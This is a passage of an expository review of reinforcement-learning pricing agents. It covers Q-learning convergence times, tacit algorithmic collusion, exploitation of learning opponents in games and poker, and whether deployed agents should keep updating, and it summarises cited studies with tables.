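Some of those entries rarely come up. In period t, each agent picks a random price with probability exp(−βt), where β sets how quickly exploration fades. An entry for an unusual combination of prices comes up by chance only if both firms chose their last prices at random and the agent chooses its current price at random. All three choices are random with probability exp(−3βt). If β is 0.00001, this happens in about 33,000 periods over a whole run, which gives each entry about ten visits. The table gives the same calculation for larger markets.

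| Market | States | Entries | Random visits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 prices | 225 | 3,375 | 10 |
| Three firms, 15 prices | 3,375 | 50,625 | 0.5 |
| Four firms, 15 prices | 50,625 | 759,375 | 0.03 |
| Two firms, 15 prices, two-period memory | 50,625 | 759,375 | 0.03 |
| Two firms, 100 prices | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 |

The agent learns little about an entry even from ten visits. With a learning rate of 0.125, the entry's starting value still makes up about a quarter of the estimate after ten updates. A higher learning rate would replace the starting value sooner, but it would also give earlier results less weight, which is a problem while the opponent is still exploring.

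The table also stores a separate value for each price. An agent that finds that one price is a poor reply to its rival therefore learns nothing about a price four cents higher, although the two would have almost the same effect.

Agents can still reach high prices without an accurate Q-table. When Calvano and colleagues raised the number of prices to 100 without slowing the decay in exploration, the profit gain was 0.70, even though the agents must have hardly updated many of their table entries.

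### What theory says about a single learner

The 1992 convergence theorem guarantees that a single Q-learner's table eventually becomes correct if the rules of its environment stay fixed, but it doesn't limit how long this takes. Later work showed that the time depends heavily on the learning rate and the discount factor γ. The usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps if γ is 0.95 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

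*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) compares two ways of lowering the learning rate. If the rate is 1/t at time t, the learning time can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), but it grows only polynomially if the rate falls more slowly, as 1/t^ω with ω between ½ and 1.

The choice of learning rate can make a large difference even in a world with one state, one action and no rewards. The correct value of the only entry is 0. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 1 and γ is 0.95. Each update with learning rate α then multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.05α. The agent needs about 560,000 updates to halve its error with a rate of 1/t, about 650 with 1/t^0.8, and about 140 with a constant rate of 0.1. The pricing experiments use constant rates, which are fast but do not meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. With a constant rate, the estimates keep fluctuating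 when results vary by chance.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, worked out how many observations Q-learning needs to bring every entry within a distance d of its correct value. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number grows in proportion to

S · A / [ (1 − γ)⁴ · d² ]

apart from logarithmic factors. They first proved this for a learner that receives a fresh observation for every entry at each step. They then showed that the fourth power also holds for an agent that updates one entry at a time as it moves from state to state. They also constructed a small problem, with four states and two actions, in which Q-learning cannot beat the fourth power.

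The formula leaves out constants, so it cannot predict how many periods a particular market requires, but it shows how quickly that number grows. Adding a third firm to the 15-price market multiplies the required number of periods by 15, halving the permitted error multiplies it by 4, and raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 625.

Some of this slowness is specific to Q-learning. For methods that first estimate how the environment works and then calculate the best policy, the number of samples needed grows with only the third power of 1/(1 − γ). Li and colleagues trace the difference to the maximum in the Q-learning update. When the agent takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high by chance, and later updates spread this error to other entries.

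Q-learning is slowest when the discount factor γ is close to 1. This is a problem for pricing, because a firm that changes prices often should value the next period's profit almost as much as this period's. Frick calculates that with half-hour periods, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of its face value. A realistic factor would be much closer to 1.

### Why two learners take longer

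These bounds assume a stationary environment. An opponent that is also learning makes the environment change, so the bounds cannot be used to predict whether two learners will converge or how long they will take.

The size of the table accounts for only a small part of the delay. As Frick points out, 20 visits to each of the 3,375 entries would take 67,500 periods if the agents explored at random throughout. But they could not learn to collude that way, because a rival that prices at random does not punish price cuts, so the best reply is whichever price earns the most in the current period.

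Den Boer and colleagues worked out when collusion first becomes possible in their two-price market. The strict policy, which charges the high price only if both firms did so last period, is an equilibrium only once each agent explores less than about 52% of the time. For the matching policy, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period, the threshold is about 29%. With β = 0.0001, exploration falls to these levels after about 6,600 and 12,300 periods. Until about period 6,600, the only equilibrium is for both firms always to charge the low price.

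Even after the threshold, the agents need some luck to learn the matching policy. Both have to discover that it pays to stay at the high price after both have charged it. At first, both charge it only when they happen to pick it at random in the same period, which occurs in about 2% of periods at the threshold and in less than 0.01% by period 40,000. They also have to make the discovery at about the same time, because an agent that starts to prefer the high price while the other still prefers the low one loses money and may go back to the low price.

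Exploration has to fall before collusion can begin, but if it falls too quickly, the coincidences it requires become too rare. Den Boer and colleagues tested this trade-off with 1,000 runs for each value of β.

| β | Period when matching becomes an equilibrium | Runs in which both firms end with the matching policy or both with the strict one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
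| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

They also tried starting exploration at the 29% threshold, so that the matching policy was an equilibrium from the first period. Convergence was still slow, and fewer runs ended with both firms using that policy. These results come from a market with only two prices. Nobody has calculated the thresholds for a market with 15 prices, but the same two obstacles should arise there.

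### Measured times

Calvano and colleagues ran their 15-price market with 100 learning rates and 100 values of β. In the middle of this range, with a learning rate of 0.125 and β = 0.00001, the agents took an average of 850,000 periods to converge. The time ranged from about 400,000 periods with the least exploration to several million with the most. These figures include the 100,000 stable periods that a run needs to count as converged.

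Most of the time is spent waiting for exploration to fade. With β = 0.00001, each agent still chooses at random with probability exp(−1), or 37%, after 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues give this probability as 14%, but that figure matches the chance that both agents choose at random in the same period (0.37 × 0.37). The chance that at least one does is 60%, so neither agent has a stable rival to learn about yet. In a run of average length, each agent makes only about 35 random choices during the last 100,000 periods.

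Convergence time is therefore largely a design choice. A designer can shorten it by making exploration fade faster. Across the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the average profit gain stayed between 0.70 and 0.90, but with the least exploration, the agents' final policies were less often best responses to each other.

If the firms change prices every 15 minutes, 850,000 periods take about 24 years. At one period per second, they take about 10 days. Calvano and colleagues suggest that one-second periods might suit some financial markets, but add that their model of supply and demand does not fit such markets. In a shop, a period has to be long enough for customers to react to the new price, or the agent has no profit to learn from.

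Online shops fall in between. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hettich (2021) calculates that the agents would need more than three years to learn, even at 30 updates an hour, the most Amazon's software interface allowed in 2020. Hettich also cites findings that the average product stayed on Amazon for only 15 to 30 days and that sellers usually waited more than half an hour between price changes. At one change every half-hour, a product listed for 30 days would have 1,440 periods.

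### Does the delay matter to a firm?

In the published version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues conclude that any collusion between Q-learning agents comes too late to matter to the firms that use them. They argue that because the agents use a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after the first 165 periods contribute less than 0.1% of the total value an agent is trying to maximise. Collusion that begins after several hundred thousand periods is worth practically nothing by this measure.

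By the same measure, profit from almost entirely random pricing does count. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that an agent follows its table less than once on average in the first 165 periods. Random pricing is profitable in this market only because of the set of available prices. If the 15 prices were spread evenly on both sides of the competitive level, two firms pricing at random would earn over a fifth less than competitive firms.

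The 165-period horizon depends on taking the discount factor literally. If a period lasts 15 minutes, the firm cares about almost nothing beyond the next 41 hours, which no real firm would accept. Learning would also take about 24 years. A real firm would care about profits that far ahead, but it would be unlikely to run an experiment for that long. If a period lasted a year, 0.95 would be an ordinary discount factor, but the agents would need 850,000 years to learn. The discount factor is better understood as a setting that makes the simulation work than as a measure of a firm's patience.

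Making the agents more patient does not solve the problem. A discount factor of 0.999975 would extend the horizon to just over 400,000 periods, but in the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1. They suggest that the correct table values become so large that the agents cannot reach them before exploration fades. Making exploration fade more slowly gives the agents more time, but it also delays collusion.

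Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open issue, but they offer two reasons why it may matter less than it seems. One is that prices start to rise long before the agents converge. To separate this rise from the effect of random pricing, they calculated what the agents would earn if they charged the competitive price whenever they were not exploring. The agents' actual profits soon exceeded this benchmark, slightly at first and then by more. Customers are therefore worse off well before the agents converge, but the paper's chart of the process still covers more than a million periods.

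They also point out that a firm could train its agent offline, where a full run takes only a few seconds of computing time. For an agent that plays Go, this completely removes the problem of slow learning in real time. But pricing agents from separate training runs lose most of their coordination when they meet. The full delay therefore applies only to firms whose agents learn from scratch in the market, while firms that train offline must either make their agents compatible or let them keep learning.

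### Faster learning methods

Much of the delay comes from the table, and using a neural network instead can avoid it. Hettich replaced the table's 3,375 separate entries with a network of about 1,650 adjustable numbers. Changing one of these numbers alters the estimates for many prices at once. The method, called deep Q-learning, also stores recent experiences (5,000 in this case) and learns from each one repeatedly.

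In the two-firm market, these agents first cut their prices and then began to raise them after about 20,000 periods. By the end of the 100,000-period runs, their profit gain was 0.63, and they punished price cuts much as the tabular agents did. They learned this quickly partly because Hettich set exploration to fade within the 100,000 periods. The profit gain fell to 0.30 with three firms and vanished by seven, and neither larger networks nor runs of 500,000 periods raised it significantly in these markets.

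Other researchers have found that deep Q-learning leads to more competition. Han (2025), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, used the same demand model, but the agents took about a million periods and ended up near the competitive price. Part of the difference may be due to the agents storing only 2,000 experiences, since Hettich had also found near-competitive prices when agents had a small store. When Han made the agents replay more of the situations in which their rival had outperformed them, they learned to charge high prices in about half as many periods.

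*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular Q-learning with deep Q-learning and PPO in several kinds of market. The two deep methods generally settled on prices closer to the competitive level. Frick describes a similar result by Asker and others, who gave Q-learning agents enough economic knowledge to estimate what every possible price would have earned, so they could update many table entries at once. The agents learned much faster, but usually settled on competitive prices.

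These studies suggest that faster learning does not reliably produce faster collusion, because an agent that adapts quickly can also find out sooner that undercutting its rival is profitable. When Hettich paired a deep Q-learning agent with a tabular one for 100,000 periods, the deep agent undercut its slower rival and earned more than the monopoly profit, while the tabular agent earned about the competitive profit. In runs of a million periods, the tabular agent had time to learn to punish, and the two eventually colluded.

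Frick's soft actor-critic agents, which can choose any price within a range, provide the strongest evidence that collusion can emerge quickly. The agents' networks generalise from each price to nearby ones, and the agents learn to explore more where the best price is less clear. Within 50,000 periods, some pairs learned to sustain high prices by punishing price cuts. The table compares this with the earlier results.

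| Method | Periods | Profit gain | Time at 15 minutes per period | Time at one hour per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | 850,000 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 24 years | 97 years |
| Deep Q-learning (Hettich) | 100,000 | 0.63 | 2.9 years | 11 years |
| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | 50,000 | 0.30 | 1.4 years | 5.7 years |

The periods in the table measure different things because Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents' policies stopped changing, whereas Hettich and Frick stopped after a fixed time. The faster agents also colluded less. In Frick's experiment, the agents' average profit gain was 0.30, below the 0.40 they would have earned by choosing prices at random.

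The share of price cuts that were unprofitable should also be interpreted with care. It was 36% after 50,000 periods but 41% after 10,000, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Near that level, a price cut gains little even if nobody punishes it. Better evidence of collusion comes from the runs in which price cuts were unprofitable at the end. In those runs, prices were high, and the rival responded to a cut by lowering its own price before both prices gradually recovered.

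Frick also mentions that PPO reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if each period lasts an hour. Those agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could easily have undercut them. But if both firms used such agents, customers would face high prices much sooner than the research on punishment suggests.

### The German petrol stations

The study of German petrol stations by Assad and others gives a real timescale to compare with these simulations. According to Frick, margins rose gradually over a couple of years after competing stations adopted pricing algorithms, and prices changed about once an hour. Two years at that rate is about 17,500 periods. The tabular agents would need almost 50 times as many, and even the soft actor-critic agents would need nearly three times as many. Hettich's agents would still have been cutting their prices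 after 17,500 periods.

The size of the increase in margins depends on which stations are included. Deng and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, give an average rise of 9%, while Frick reports a rise of almost a third for stations whose nearby competitors had also adopted algorithms.

The gradual rise is consistent with algorithms learning to collude, but it isn't enough to establish that as the cause. The stations may have used software with a faster learning method, or software that its supplier had already trained on past data. The algorithms might also have followed fixed rules while managers adjusted the settings as they saw how competitors responded. Frick notes that the timescale also matches Byrne and de Roos's study of collusion between people, so the pace of the increase doesn't show whether the software or its owners were learning.

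## Whether a deployed agent should keep learning

An agent that trains offline avoids years of slow learning in a real market, but the first rivals it meets there are strangers. Its owner has to decide how far the agent may change in response to them. The main options are:

- Freeze the policy.
- Let the agent update its policy from real results, but always take the action it currently rates highest.
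- Let it update and also explore.
- Keep the trained policy as a base, and search or model the opponent during play.

A frozen agent doesn't waste rounds on experiments, and its owner can test its responses before deploying it. But it never corrects a mistake, so an opponent who finds a winning trick can keep using it, as Kellin Pelrine did against a KataGo-based program. A learning agent can correct its mistakes, though perhaps only after many losses, and its opponents can influence what it learns.

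### The gamble in exploiting a habit

In the game with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, Row's equilibrium strategy earns 0.2 on average against any opponent. If a rival picks Column 1 in 70% of rounds, Row can earn an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 by always playing Row 1. But if the rival notices and switches to Column 2, Row loses 1 each round for as long as it keeps playing Row 1.

If the habit lasts for a share f of the rounds, and Row plays Row 1 throughout, adapting beats the safe strategy when

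1.1f − (1 − f) > 0.2

which means f must be greater than 4/7, or about 57%. A Row player who notices the switch can do better by returning to the safe strategy. Row gains 0.9 per round while the habit lasts and loses 1.2 per round between the switch and its own reaction, so ten rounds of delay cancel the profit from about thirteen rounds of exploitation.

Row also needs time to detect the rival's habit. Row 1 beats the equilibrium strategy whenever the rival plays Column 1 more than 40% of the time. Row can distinguish a frequency of 70% from 40% after about a dozen rounds, but needs about 400 rounds to distinguish 45% from 40% with similar confidence, and exploiting a 45% frequency earns only 0.15 extra per round.

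In this game, Row sees the rival's choice whatever it plays itself, so it can learn about the rival without changing its own play. In poker, a player who folds usually keeps their cards hidden. A pricing agent never sees what it would have earned at a price it did not charge, so it may have to try other prices to find out.

### How a rival can steer a learner

Suppose Row counts the rival's past choices and always plays the best reply to their average. It plays Row 1 if Column 1 makes up more than 40% of past rounds, and Row 2 if less. A rival who knows this rule can predict each move and answer Row 1 with Column 2 and Row 2 with Column 1, so Row loses 1 in every round. Column 1's share stays close to 40%, so the count never shows a habit that Row could exploit.

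No-regret algorithms prevent such steady losses, usually by randomising. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), a rival's total winnings in a zero-sum game are at most the game's value to the rival multiplied by the number of rounds, plus the learner's total regret. Regret per round shrinks over time, so a rival gains little extra per round in a long match. In a short match, it can be worth designing a strategy to win that extra amount.

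A learning agent has less protection in general-sum games. The Stackelberg payoff is what a player earns by committing to the best possible strategy and letting the other player respond to it. Many learners are "mean-based", meaning they favour actions that would have earned the most against the opponent's past play. *No Coin Left Behind* cites earlier work in which a strategic rival earned more than the Stackelberg payoff against such learners, by an amount that grew in proportion to the number of rounds. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) finds that the best plan against such a learner is hard to compute, but a rival can still gain from a plan that isn't the best.

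Pricing agents have the same weakness. In simulations, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by Mistake*, found that more sophisticated algorithms can exploit Q-learners that have learned to charge high prices. Hettich's deep Q-learning agent exploited a tabular agent in this way for 100,000 periods, but in longer runs continued learning also allowed the tabular agent to defend itself by punishing its opponent.

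### Exploiting opponents with a limit on losses

Poker researchers have looked for ways to exploit weak opponents without becoming easy to exploit. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposed choosing among ε-safe strategies, whose worst-case expected payoff is at most ε below the value of the game. In the example game, with ε = 0.2, Row can play Row 1 half the time, which earns 0.35 against the 70% habit and 0 in the worst case. Row gains an extra 0.075 for each 0.1 it puts at risk, as long as the habit lasts.

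*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) went further, presenting algorithms that exploit opponents while still guaranteeing the value of the game on average. The agent risks only what its opponent has already given away through "gifts", which are mistakes that lose value even against an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that such safe exploitation was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

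The 70% habit is not a gift. Row's equilibrium strategy earns 0.2 against both columns, so the rival loses nothing by favouring one of them, and Row cannot exploit the habit without putting its guarantee at risk. But suppose the game had a third column that paid Row 1 whichever row it chose:

1. The rival plays Column 3. Row earns 1 instead of 0.2 and records a credit of 0.8.
2. The rival makes the same mistake again, which raises the credit to 1.6.
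3. Playing Row 1 for certain could earn as little as −1, which is 1.2 below the value of the game. Row can now afford this for one round.
4. If the rival replies with Column 2, Row loses 1 and still has a credit of 0.4.

Row has then earned 1 in three rounds, more than the 0.6 that the equilibrium strategy guarantees on average.

This method needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which agents for large games rarely have. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure losses against the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy instead of the value of the game. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues also argue that the traditional standard is too strict, because in complex games even strategies that do not try to exploit anyone may be exploitable.

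#### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a practical compromise for large games. The agent computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which its opponent follows a known model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The agent's side of that equilibrium is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with an equal or better worst case earns more against the model.

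In the example game, the response switches from the equilibrium strategy to always playing Row 1 when p passes 4/7, the same threshold as before. Poker has many strategies between these extremes, and an agent that gives up a little profit against the model can become much harder to exploit.

Johanson and colleagues tested this in two-player limit Texas hold 'em. They modeled each program from, typically, five million hands of its play, then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to the model. They set p so that the restricted response could lose at most about 100 units per hand in a simplified version of the game. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 units per hand. The table shows winnings against the target program and the average against seven others, with a near-equilibrium program for comparison.

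| Target program | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted response: target | Restricted response: others | Near-equilibrium: target | Near-equilibrium: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 | 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 | 58 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 | 54 |

The best responses won the most against their targets but lost heavily to most other programs. The restricted responses, which exploited their targets only to a limited degree, kept some of the extra winnings and still beat the other programs on average, though by less than the near-equilibrium program did.

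The researchers also built agents that chose among four of these responses during play, using a UCB rule to favour whichever had done well so far. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar programs, the agent with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while the agent with plain best responses did poorly. Because the strategies stayed fixed, the agent could adapt within a short match without learning a new policy.

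#### Checking a new strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that starts from an equilibrium strategy and records how often its opponent takes each action. Once the agent has strong statistical evidence that the opponent is departing from equilibrium play, it computes a restricted response. Before using that response, the agent calculates exactly how much the worst possible opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if the loss would exceed a fixed limit.

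The agent played Leduc poker with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. It played 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents and found a way to exploit 13 of them. By the final fifth of the hands, it was winning 0.21 chips per hand more than the equilibrium strategy guarantees. An agent that knew every opponent's strategy from the start would have won 1.17 more.

The budget also protected the agent against an opponent that set a trap by playing badly until the agent changed its strategy, then switching to the best response. An agent with the same detection method but no budget lost 1.25 chips per hand, while the agent with the budget lost 0.009.

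The agent gathered evidence slowly. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the expected 10%, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Among 12 opponents with small errors spread throughout their play, the agent had adjusted its play against one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

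Li and Huang also tested their agent on Liar's Dice against twelve opponents trained with a self-play algorithm. It gained only 0.0065 per hand on average. With perfect knowledge of these opponents, it could have gained 0.48 per hand against the least trained and 0.03 against the most trained. As self-play brings opponents closer to equilibrium, there is less to gain from adapting to them.

The safety check requires an exact calculation of the worst case, which takes milliseconds in these small games but is infeasible for Go or a large video game. An agent for a larger game can still search without modelling its opponent. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how a poker program can recompute the rest of its strategy during a hand, including its replies to bets that its original strategy did not cover. Libratus used this method.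 Because the program does not rely on a model learned from earlier hands, an opponent cannot use those hands to mislead it. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adds an opponent model to this kind of search to balance safety against exploitation.

### Updating rematched pricing agents

Pricing agents may need to adapt before they can cooperate. Two frozen agents from separate training runs usually fail to keep prices high, so continued learning could benefit both at their customers' expense.

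Without exploration, a Q-learning agent changes its price only when the table entry for its usual price falls below the next best entry. Suppose the usual price has a value of 50 and the next best has 46. Against a new rival, each update uses an estimate of 30 for the usual price. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry falls to 40 after one update, and the agent switches. With a rate of 0.05 it needs five updates, and with 0.005 it needs 45. A slow learner keeps a useful policy through a few bad results, but it also keeps a harmful one for longer.

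When Calvano and colleagues let their rematched agents update without exploring, the agents settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time. Their final profit gain was somewhat lower than in training, but turning exploration back on restored the original level. A tenth of the average training time is 85,000 periods, or about 2.4 years if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues report a recovery time of roughly 40,000 periods, or a little over a year at the same rate.

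Eschenbaum and colleagues found a similar recovery. When the agents kept learning, average profits were already above the competitive level during the first 1,000 periods. Once the agents had settled, each firm's average profit gain was between 0.65 and 0.88, even when its rival's costs differed from those of its training partner. But Eschenbaum and colleagues judged that the process would probably take too long for a real market.

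Updating had the opposite effect on agents that could see only their own last price. These agents already kept prices high with unfamiliar rivals, and profits were lower if they kept updating than if they stayed frozen. This may be because updating lets each agent discover that a lower price earns more, and neither can learn to punish the other for it.

Exploration also costs firms money, and how much depends on the available prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues calculated that if both firms price at random, they earn 13% more than competitive firms at the lowest cost level but 73% less at the highest. (The paper prints these as 0.13% and −0.73%, but they fit its market model only if read as fractions.) Exploration can also hurt a firm that doesn't explore. At the highest cost level, a firm that responds optimally to a rival pricing at random earns 15% less than it would under competition.

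### Choosing a policy and a learning rate together

Luo and colleagues treated the choice of a trained policy and an update rule as a game, which they call a meta-game. Each firm chooses a type of policy and a learning rate. The researchers simulated every pairing to fill in a payoff table, then looked for its equilibria.

They sorted the policies by two measures. Paired cooperativeness is how much two policies earn with each other, averaged over all possible starting prices. Cooperative robustness is how much a policy and a best response to it each earn when they play each other. If both earn a lot, the policy can cooperate without being easy to exploit. If only the best response earns a lot, the policy is exploitable. If both earn little, they are competing.

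Luo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The copycat policy is robust because the best response to it is to cooperate. An opponent who always defects can exploit the matching policy from the two-price market. In the equilibrium they found, the copycat policy stays unchanged while the matching policy updates.

For the pricing market, the researchers used three types of trained policy. "Less colluding" policies had earned relatively little with their training partners. "Colluding" policies had earned a lot, but a best response could exploit them. "Robust colluding" policies had earned a lot and were hard to exploit. Each type could learn at a rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, and a randomly initialised agent with a rate of 0.5 made a tenth option. No policy played against its own training partner. The researchers evaluated profits at 10,000 periods, or about three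 months at one price change every 15 minutes.

The table gives each option's average profit gain against opponents drawn equally from all ten.

| Starting policy | Learning rate | Both firms' cost 1.0 | Both firms' cost 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Less colluding | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Less colluding | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Colluding but fragile | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
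| Colluding but fragile | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Colluding but fragile | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Robust colluding | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Robust colluding | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Robust colluding | 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that robust policies do best with small updates and fragile ones with large updates. The table supports this for fragile policies at both cost levels. For robust policies, the smallest learning rate did best when both costs were 0.8, but the largest did slightly better when both were 1.0. The conclusion about robust policies rests mainly on a different comparison, which pairs each option with every other and scores how close it comes to the best available reply.

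When both costs are 1.0, the meta-game has an equilibrium in which both firms start with a fragile colluding policy and learn at a rate of 0.5, for a profit gain of about 0.70. In another equilibrium, firms randomise between this option and robust policies, and the profit gain is about 0.50. Firms that choose in their own interest can therefore reach high prices within three months, even if their agents trained separately.

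This recovery depends partly on optimistic starting values. Luo and colleagues rescaled each agent's table so that its highest value matched the profit from lasting collusion. An agent with such values keeps trying other prices when one earns less than expected. With more pessimistic values, agents adapted and colluded less. Robust policies also became more common in equilibrium when the researchers shortened the horizon to 3,000 periods, because fragile policies had less time to adapt.

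Lower costs reduced collusion even when both firms had them, probably because undercutting became more profitable. Unequal costs reduced it more. When one firm's cost was 1.0 and the other's was 0.8, the low-cost firm chose a less collusive policy with the smallest learning rate 91% of the time. The high-cost firm always chose the smallest learning rate, and chose a robust policy 76% of the time. Collusion did not last, because the low-cost firm had more to gain from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits under even more unequal costs, but they gave both firms the same learning settings rather than letting each choose. The meta-game assumes that each firm knows its rival's cost, which real firms may have to guess.

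#### UCB and language models

Agents trained with UCB kept prices higher than the Q-learning agents did. In one equilibrium, firms chose fragile and robust colluding policies equally often, both at an update rate of 0.5. But a Q-learning agent with a random starting table was a best response to most of the UCB options, even though most trained Q-learning agents could easily exploit it. High profits among UCB agents are therefore weak evidence that a firm should use UCB, since its rival may choose something else.

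Luo and colleagues also tested GPT5-mini, a small language model well behind the best current ones. A language model can adapt by reading a record of past prices, without changing its parameters. The researchers gave it different practice histories and instructions, then let it play 50 rounds with four possible prices.

Agents with two of the set-ups colluded almost fully, both with copies of themselves and with each other. One set-up gave the model a history of play against a robust Q-learning policy but no advice on strategy. The other gave it a history of play against the copycat and advised it to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. The agent with this second set-up sometimes restored high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying a high price. Without practice history or advice, the model charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices.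 The experiment used only six set-ups, so the results may not hold for a wider choice of prompts or for stronger models.

### Conditions that favour each option

Freezing a policy makes most sense when learning could weaken a known guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, unfamiliar opponents can do little to exploit an agent close to equilibrium, and learning from them could move it away from equilibrium. Freezing also suits short encounters, which end before learning can help much, and agents that already do well with unfamiliar partners. Freezing is riskier if opponents can practise against a copy of the agent.

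Updating without exploration suits long relationships in which both sides can gain from cooperation. The agent needs to learn quickly if its policy is fragile, but slower updates are often enough if the policy is robust. In either case, the owner should test the agent against a rival that tries to mislead it, since good results with an honest learner don't show how it would respond.

Exploration is reasonable where a bad action does little harm, but a self-driving car should not swerve at random to find out how oncoming drivers respond. Developers can explore in simulation instead and deploy a new frozen version after testing it. KataGo's developers improved their program this way, retraining it on ring positions and releasing new networks. The delay between versions gives opponents time to exploit a known weakness, but an opponent cannot change the policy during a match.

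Modelling an opponent during play works best when the opponent makes large, frequent mistakes and the match is long enough to reveal them. Developers also need a way to calculate how much a new strategy could lose. They can do this for small poker games, but rarely for markets, where a firm doesn't know exactly how customers will respond or what its rivals' costs are.
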